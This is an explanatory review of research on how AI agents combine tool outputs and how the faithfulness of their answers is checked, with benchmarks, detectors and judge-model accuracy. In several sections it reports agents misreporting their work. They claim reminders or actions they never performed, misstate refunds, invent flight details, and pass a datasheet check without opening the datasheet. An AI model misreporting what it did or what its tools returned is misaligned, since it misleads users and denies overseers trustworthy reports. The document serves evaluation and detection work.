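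The cancer agent's radiology reports contained omissions and mistakes, but Ferber and colleagues judged that the reports still guided its decisions effectively. They had no reference outlines to compare with MedSAM's, so they instead checked whether the agent reached the right clinical conclusion.

That can hide a measurement error. In one case, the agent divided two tumour areas and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. If MedSAM had made the second area 20% too large, the factor would have been 2.57, and the agent would still have concluded that the tumour was growing. For a tumour near the threshold between stable and growing, the same error could change the treatment.

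The agent handled conflicting evidence well in two cases. When the patient's description and the tissue models disagreed about a mutation, it pointed out the discrepancy, recommended a further genetic test and set out treatment options for each possible result. This is much more useful to a doctor than a blended probability.

An agent can also discard a good output. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) describes a case in which a segmentation tool outlined a lesion on a lung scan almost correctly. The agent discarded that outline, marked a wrong point itself and accepted the outline that the tool drew around that point.

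### Hedges lost in rewriting

The closest evidence on whether models drop doubts comes from tests in which they rewrite text written by people. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents and labelled 9,184 findings by how certain the wording was, from "no evidence of" through "likely" and "possible" to "rule out". Three models summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them for patients. In half of the runs, the prompt told the model to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table gives the range across the three models, counting only findings that still appeared in the new text.

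| Task | Kept the level of certainty | Removed the marker and stated the finding as definite |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for clinicians | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| The same, told to preserve uncertainty | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Rewrite for patients | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| The same, told to preserve uncertainty | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The models could often recognise the wording they failed to keep. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right level of certainty for 78.4% of a sample.

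These percentages overstate the share of doubts that are lost, because about 35% of the labelled findings are firm negatives such as "no pneumonia", which express no doubt. The labels also come from a program that searches for about 90 listed phrases, and reviewers found it was right 82% of the time.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, instead had GPT-5.4 mini compare each original with its rewrite, without telling it which was which. When five models paraphrased single sentences from radiology reports, they changed the certainty of 24% to 38% of them, but only 2% to 5% of sentences changed in certainty when the models paraphrased whole reports.

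Part of the gap may come from sampling, since the researchers chose half of the single sentences for containing a hedge. People also often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, and nobody has compared the whole-report method with human judgements. The true rate for a typical report could therefore be well below the clinical benchmark's figures.

The errors are more consistent in direction. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the radiology sentences. Repeated rewriting raised certainty in more sentences, which matters for systems that pass a finding through several agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

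Larger models weren't reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences, and Haiku changed 29.1%. GPT-5.4 changed 19.0%, more than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

Explicit instructions helped here too, but mostly by balancing the errors. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing unsupported, the share of news-style rewrites that distorted scientific findings fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The models then lowered certainty about as often as they raised it, so a developer who checked only average confidence would miss the remaining distortions.

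Summaries can also omit the limits of a finding. If a drug helped patients in one trial, a summary might report that the drug helps patients. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that the odds of such a generalised conclusion were about twice as high in language models' summaries as in the original abstracts.

None of these tests started from a specialist model's numerical output. A language model might preserve "0.58" better than "possible", because it can copy a number exactly, or it might restate both as claims without any uncertainty.

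### Passing on the alternatives

An agent can pass on a confidence score and still leave out information the next step needs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent can produce the same output whether it was nearly tied between two options or firmly decided on one. The next agent then treats both as settled. In their experiments, every model was less overconfident about earlier outputs when it also received a signal of how uncertain those outputs were.

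One proposal is to pass on part of the first model's internal state, which holds more information than a single number. This could help another model, but a person reading the answer can't use it, and developers often have no access to the internals of commercial models. *LProp* (2026) notes that spelling out every alternative in words gives each later step more text to read.

The list can be short for a specialist model with only a few likely answers. If the aggregator received only "two, 0.46" from the question-answering model for the dinner photo, it would have an answer that contradicts the caption, but not the model's second most likely answer, "three" at 0.41, which agrees with the caption.

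## How combined answers are checked and how far the checks can be trusted

A person could find many unfaithful answers by comparing each one with all the tool outputs behind it. But users rarely get those outputs, and a heavily used system produces too many answers for its developers to read, so the developers need automatic checks.

If a check caught nearly every unfaithful answer, a developer could withhold any answer that failed and otherwise let the model decide how much to rely on each tool. A developer has more reason to use a side channel, or to make the model state what each tool returned, if the check misses many unfaithful answers.

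### Comparing the answer with stored data

In the strictest check, a program stores every tool output and compares it with the values in the answer, without using a language model. Hoang's scoring program did this for flight tables. A program can also check whether the answer includes a required statement, such as the failure status in Sethi and Kenzhebayev's tests.

This check would have caught the 77.8% in HuggingGPT's answer about the tiger, because none of the printed outputs contained that number. It might also have flagged the 88%, which came from a score of 0.886, unless the developer allowed for rounding. Correct arithmetic can cause false alarms too. If one database lists 12 chairs and another lists 30, the check would flag the correct total of 42 because neither output contains it.

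The check can also pass a false sentence. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of an answer stating that an account exceeded its limit. The account's value and the limit may both match the records even if the value is not above the limit. Exact comparison therefore works best for tables, where each value has a fixed place and meaning.

### Checking one claim at a time

For prose, a common method is to split the answer into separate claims and test each one against the outputs. Suppose an employee asks who owns a software feature, when it is due and whether anything is blocking it. Two tools respond:

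- The specification lists Maya as the owner.
- The task tracker gives a due date of 14 March and five tasks, two of them closed. It also lists the feature as blocked by a legal review.

The model then writes:

> Maya owns the feature, which is due on 14 March. Two of its five tasks are still open, so it will probably be late. I've sent her a reminder.

The system has no tool for sending messages. This answer contains five claims.

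| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maya owns the feature | Specification | Supported |
| It is due on 14 March | Task tracker | Supported |
| Two of the five tasks are open | The tracker lists two as closed, so three are open | Contradicted |
| It will probably be late | None | Unsupported |
| The assistant sent a reminder | None | Unsupported |

*Replayable Financial Agents* writes the score as

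F = (1 / |C|) × Σ 1{g(c, E) = supported}

C is the set of claims, E is the stored evidence, and g is the rule that decides whether the evidence supports a claim c. The sum counts the supported claims, so this answer scores 2/5, or 40%. The rule g has to do more than match numbers, because the third claim is unsupported even though "two" and "five" both appear in the tracker's output.

The average can hide serious errors in a long answer. If the model had added ten correct details about the feature, the score would rise to 12/15, or 80%, with the same three faults. A developer who cares about the false reminder should check the number of faults as well as the average. An answer with no checkable claims has no score, and the paper recommends reporting this instead of giving it full marks.

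Rereading the tool outputs isn't enough to verify every claim. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a system that explains the choices of a model playing a video game. If a draft explanation includes the claim that the model made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising iron, the system can change the state of the game and check how the model acts. It runs up to three of these tests per claim.

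### Checking for what is missing

The answer about Maya's feature doesn't mention the legal review, although the user asked what was blocking the work. None of the five claims is about the review, so the omission doesn't lower the score.

To find omissions, the checker lists what the user needed and looks for each item in the answer. Here the answer gives the owner and due date but not the blocker, so it scores 2/3.

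*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for 1,000 tasks that run on 36 real tool servers. Each task has a list of claims, 4.7 on average, that a correct answer should contain. A judge model scores the answer against each claim separately, giving one point, half a point or none. An answer passes if its average score is at least 0.75.

In one task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper about advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. Three campaigns tie for the highest rate. The five expected claims cover the paper's title, its abstract, the tie, the three dates and the three localities. An answer that leaves out all the localities scores 4/5 and passes, even though the user asked for them.

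The judge isn't given the tool outputs, so it can't penalise unsupported additions. An answer with all five claims and an invented sixth could still get full marks. The judge's instructions also count numbers within 5% of the expected one as matching, so the giraffe score of 0.998 in the HuggingGPT demonstration would match the detector's actual score of 0.969.

Raising the pass mark from 0.75 to 0.90 cut GPT-5.5's pass rate from 75.3% of tasks to 56.4%. A full check would test what the answer says against the tool outputs and use the user's request to find what the answer leaves out.

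### Detectors trained on labelled errors

A trained detector reads the request, the tool outputs and the answer, and marks the words that the outputs don't support. It can be much smaller and cheaper than a leading language model, but it needs many labelled examples.

Ivanov and colleagues published ToolHACE, a collection of 48,741 labeled examples, in October 2026. The five labels are correct, contradiction, unsupported addition, reference to an action that no available tool can perform, and omission. About 56% of the examples contain an error.

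Most of the errors are artificial. The researchers started with correct answers from existing tool dialogues and often edited the tool output instead of the answer. In one example, a colour converter returns R=184, G=147 and B=115, and the answer repeats all three. Deleting R and B from the converter's output leaves those two values in the answer unsupported, so the researchers know exactly which words are wrong without asking anyone to mark them. For other examples, a language model added an unsupported sentence to the answer or left out something the user needed.

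Artificial errors can contain clues that let a detector find them without using the tool output. At first, 99% of the examples about impossible actions ended with an offer beginning "Would you like". Answers with additions were also longer than correct ones, and answers with omissions were shorter. The researchers reworded the offers and put similar ones into correct examples. They also paired faulty examples with correct ones that had the same answer but a different tool output, to remove length as a clue, but other clues may remain.

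Of 9,163 natural answers collected from four small models, judge models labelled 2,155 (23.5%) as unfaithful. Omissions were the most common type, at 32.7% of the unfaithful answers, while contradictions made up 14.2%.

The 23.5% figure is rough. The judges received at most 2,500 characters of each tool output, so a correct detail from further down a long output could look invented. Two judges labelled every answer, and GPT-4o reviewed all the answers that both had marked as unfaithful but only a random 15% of their disagreements.

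### What the detectors found

The table shows each detector's F1 score on the ToolHACE test set. F1 combines the share of a detector's flags that are correct with the share of real errors it finds, and a perfect score is 100. Prompted models received only instructions, while the others were trained on labelled examples.

| Detector | Training examples | Marking the wrong words | Detecting omissions |
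|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 65.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None | 65.5 | 37.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | None | 67.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Answers based on documents and tables (RAGTruth) | 44.3 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | A different set of tool dialogues (Glaive) | 47.3 | – |
| ModernBERT-large | ToolHACE | 64.7 | – |
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 79.0 | 93.3 |

A detector trained on document-based answers didn't work well on tool-based ones, especially for contradictions, where it scored 22 at marking which words were wrong. The same model scored 72 when trained on ToolHACE, and the prompted models scored between 51 and 56.

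Ivanov and colleagues made the Glaive errors with the same editing procedure but started from a different collection of tool dialogues, and the detector scored only 47.3. Training on tool data in general therefore isn't enough, and a detector that scores 79.0 on ToolHACE could do much worse on the outputs of another company's tools.

The scoring is also strict about where an error begins and ends. A mark counts only if it overlaps with the correct mark on at least 75% of the text that the two cover together. If "14 March" is wrong and a detector marks "due on 14 March", they share 8 of 15 characters, so the mark counts as a miss. That mark might still be good enough for a developer who only wants to warn the user.

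The comparison may be slightly unfair to the prompted models. GPT-4o's instructions put invented facts in the same category as offers of impossible actions, but the dataset labels invented facts as unsupported additions. The scoring requires the category to match the dataset's label, so GPT-4o could lose points for following its instructions.

### Why omissions need a different kind of detector

ModernBERT labels each piece of text in the answer as supported or not, so it has nothing to label when the answer leaves out the legal review. A detector of this kind would miss such omissions, which are the most common fault in the natural answers.

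The Qwen detectors instead write out the type of error and a list of wrong passages. For an omission, they can name the type and leave the list empty. The version trained on ToolHACE scored 93.3 on omissions, so they can be detected. But the researchers don't report a separate score for natural omissions. Many of the artificial ones drop an item that the user plainly asked for, which may be easier to notice than a missing caveat.

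When annotators reviewed 500 examples, they agreed with 97% of the omission labels and 90% of the labels for impossible actions. Judge models had already removed doubtful examples from the test set, which may have raised these figures.

### Usefulness and faithfulness as separate verdicts

A judge model can consider the whole answer, including whether it is useful. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained a small agent to find and call tools, using a judge that gives three verdicts:

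- Quality is whether the answer completes everything the user requested, with correct content.
- Faithfulness is whether the tool results support the claims that the answer presents as coming from tools.
- Utility is whether the tool results contain enough evidence for the task, regardless of what the answer does with them.

Separate verdicts for Faithfulness, Utility and Quality distinguish cases that a single score would mix up. If the tools return everything needed but the answer omits half of it, only Quality falls. If the tools return nothing useful and the agent says so, the answer is faithful but fails on Utility and Quality. An answer that makes no claims based on tool results automatically counts as faithful, so a high Faithfulness score is of little use alone.

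However, the system loses much of this detail when it converts the verdicts into a training reward. A complete and faithful answer with enough evidence gets a reward of 1.5. If the tools fail, honestly reporting the failure gets −0.5, the same as inventing an answer. An unfaithful answer gets 0 if the tools returned enough evidence, which is higher than the reward for honestly reporting a tool failure.

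Yue and colleagues designed the reward for tasks that the agent should be able to complete, so they had a reason to discourage giving up. But after a tool failure, this part of the reward gives the agent no incentive to tell the truth. Other systems could use the three verdicts without the reward.

### Successful tasks with false statements

An agent can get a high task score even when it tells users false things. On τ-bench, agents handle requests from simulated airline or shop customers, and success depends largely on whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. An agent could therefore enter the correct refund in the database, tell the customer the wrong amount and still succeed.

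Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined successful conversations from three models. They used GPT-5 as the judge and withdrew credit if a conversation failed any of six checks. Four covered whether the agent:

- followed company policy;
- described the policy accurately;
- did what it claimed to have done;
- reported tool data accurately.

The other two checks were whether it respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered every question. Cao and colleagues call a success that fails any of the checks a "corrupt success".

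| Model and setting | Original success rate | Success with all six checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks can change which model looks better. In the shop, Mistral originally scored higher than Kimi but scored much lower after the checks.

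A minority of these violations involved misreported tool data. In the airline conversations, such errors made up 5.4% of GPT-5's violations, 17.4% of Kimi's and 28.4% of Mistral's. GPT-5 more often broke or misdescribed a policy, and it sometimes promised an action without making the tool call. Mistral made arithmetic mistakes in refunds and invented flight details.

The score for accurate data measures faithfulness to the tools better than the rate of corrupt successes does. GPT-5 reported tool data accurately in 97% of shop conversations and 99% of airline ones, while Mistral did so in 59% and 45%, so misreporting depends heavily on the model. The 27–78% range for corrupt successes doesn't measure how often models misreport tool outputs.

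### Misreading an output or combining outputs wrongly

Even when a task score detects a failure, it doesn't identify the cause. Bandi and colleagues had a judge model assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures by 20 models. They distinguish misparsing, such as reading the wrong row of a table, from faulty synthesis, where a model reads the outputs correctly but combines them wrongly. Their example of a third category, invented facts, is a model that writes 54,000 when the tool returned a population of 45,000.

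Across all the models, faulty synthesis caused 12.0% of failures, misparsing 7.6% and invented facts 4.1%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 25.0%, 4.8% and 7.9%. A clearer table or a side channel might prevent a misreading, but neither would stop a model from drawing the wrong conclusion from two correct tables.

These are shares of failures, so a model can have a larger share of one type simply because it makes fewer mistakes of other types. But faulty synthesis was also more common as a share of all tasks in Opus 4.7, at about 5%, than in the older Opus 4.6, at about 2%. Opus 4.7 had more chances to make a mistake when combining the evidence because it rarely stopped before it had all of it, as Opus 4.6 often did.

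The categories overlap. The judge's instructions give averaging the wrong column as an example of faulty synthesis, but that could also count as reading the wrong field. The judge may choose faulty synthesis only when several other labels fit less well. It examined only failed tasks, so the figures leave out mistakes in answers that reached the pass mark.

### How often judge models agree with people

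Most of the results above depend on the accuracy of judge models. Several studies compared these models' judgments with people's, but the judging tasks differed between studies.

| Study | What the judge had to decide | Agreement with people | Cases checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and Kenzhebayev | Whether an answer honestly reported a failed tool | 94.4% | Part of a sample of 30 |
| Cao and colleagues | Whether a conversation contained a particular violation | 89.3% | 150 |
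| Yue and colleagues | Quality | 89% | 100 |
| Yue and colleagues | Faithfulness | 83% | 100 |
| Yue and colleagues | Utility | 81% | 100 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | What kind of error a sentence contained, if any | 76% | 50 |

Agreement was highest when the judge only had to decide whether an answer admitted a failure, and lowest when it had to check sentences and citations against long notes. This makes sense, but the samples are small, so the 95% margin of error is about 7 points for Yue and colleagues' Faithfulness figure and about 12 points for Hirsch and colleagues'.

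The agreement percentages also depend on how many answers were faulty. Yue and colleagues don't report how many of their 100 answers were faithful, but if 83 were, a judge that marked every answer as faithful would also agree with people 83% of the time. For the same reason, an agreement rate from one set of answers may not apply to another with fewer errors.

Suppose 5% of a system's answers are unfaithful, and a judge is right 83% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would catch about 42 of the 50 unfaithful ones and wrongly flag about 162 faithful ones. Only about a fifth of the flagged answers would be unfaithful. Counting the flagged answers would give an error rate of about 20%, four times the true rate. The judge could still help to compare two systems, but it would be a poor way to decide which answers to block.

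Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline conversations that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed about 95% of them. They didn't do the same for conversations that the judge had passed, so the true rate of corrupt success could be higher than they report. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, which could have raised its own score if it tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes.

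Using several judges helps less if they share a weakness. Bandi and colleagues scored every answer with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each tested model's highest and lowest pass rates from the three judges differed by only 2.1 to 4.6 points. But all three judges had the same instructions, including the 5% allowance for numbers, so they would tend to accept the same small errors. The differences between judges still affected the rankings near the top, where Claude Opus 4.7 came second with one judge and fifth with another.

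### When the tool output misleads the judge too

A judge may repeat the aggregator's mistake if both read the same misleading output. Suppose an order database returns "12 orders found" but has searched only the first page of results. The aggregator tells the user that there are 12 orders, and the judge accepts the answer because it matches the output. If the tool had returned "12 orders found on page 1 of 5", both would have been more likely to catch the error.

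*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) varied the wording of tool results without changing the results themselves. With clear wording, agents made far fewer unsupported claims about what a search had covered, whether it was complete and how certain its results were. Wording made little difference to claims about where information came from.

The unclear wording also misled the judges, who reversed their verdicts on the same false answers when they saw the clearer wording. In a further test, researchers gave the judges the verified facts and asked whether the answers were correct, and the judges rejected every selected false answer about coverage or completeness. Their mistakes had come from the information they received, so a more capable judge given the same unclear output might not have done better.

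This limits every check that assumes the tool output is correct. A program that compares values exactly would also pass "12 orders". Developers therefore need to test the text their tools return, as well as the answers models write from it.

### Finding the step that caused an error

A check may correctly reject an answer without helping anyone fix the system. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find where an agent first went wrong. Its 693 records of agents at work averaged 7.6 steps each, and 443 of them ended in a wrong answer.

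The responsible step is defined as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right final answer. If an agent looks up the wrong city's weather and reports it accurately, the lookup is the responsible step.

The best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 scored 32.7%. Its score rose to 42.7% when it read the record one step at a time and stopped at the first error it found, but this method used more than three times as many tokens. Three models averaged 29.9% on records with up to five steps and 11.4% on records with eleven or more.

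Scores were lowest for errors in tool use. The five commercial models averaged 11.6%, and the best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reached 19.4%. This category covers missing calls, unnecessary calls, wrong inputs and calls that conflict with each other. It doesn't cover misreporting what a tool returned, so the 11.6% doesn't measure how well models find unfaithful statements.

Two features of the test also make the models look worse than they might in practice. The researchers removed many of the easy cases by leaving out records on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all gave the same diagnosis. The task is also hard for people, as the annotators initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time. All 13 models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

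AgentHallu starts from the correct final answer, which a developer usually doesn't have. Hirsch and colleagues' tracing method doesn't need the correct answer, but it passes an agent that faithfully repeats a false source. AgentHallu can count that as an error.

### A right answer from an unopened source

An answer can pass a check against its source even if the agent never read the source. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a case from a company's system for extracting technical values from electronic datasheets. While comparing models for the system, the researchers found one that passed the fidelity check without making any tool calls, and so without opening the datasheet.

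The values were good enough to pass, so someone who needed only those values might not have cared how the model produced them. But the result gives little reason to trust the model with the next datasheet. For example, a model might reproduce a common part's values from its training data, then guess the values for an unfamiliar part. Comparing the answer with the datasheet can't reveal this as long as the values match.

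A log of tool calls can reveal skipped steps that a fidelity check misses. The researchers recorded every call with its inputs, outputs and timing, and wrote rules to flag answers that passed the fidelity check even though the agent had skipped navigating the datasheet or verifying the result. The rules raised no false alarms on 207 clean runs and caught all 50 faults the researchers had planted.

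The checks raised no false alarms in 207 runs, which is useful evidence, although the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. They also caught all 50 planted faults, but this is less informative. The paper describes this result as true by construction, because the planted faults were of the kind the rules look for. The checks could still miss other kinds of fault.

Checking the log for tool calls takes little compute and doesn't depend on a judge model, so it makes sense to do it alongside a check of the answer. But the log shows only that the agent opened a source, not that it used what it read. Some models in Soni's tests called a tool and then ignored the result, and a rule that only looked for a call would have passed all of those cases.
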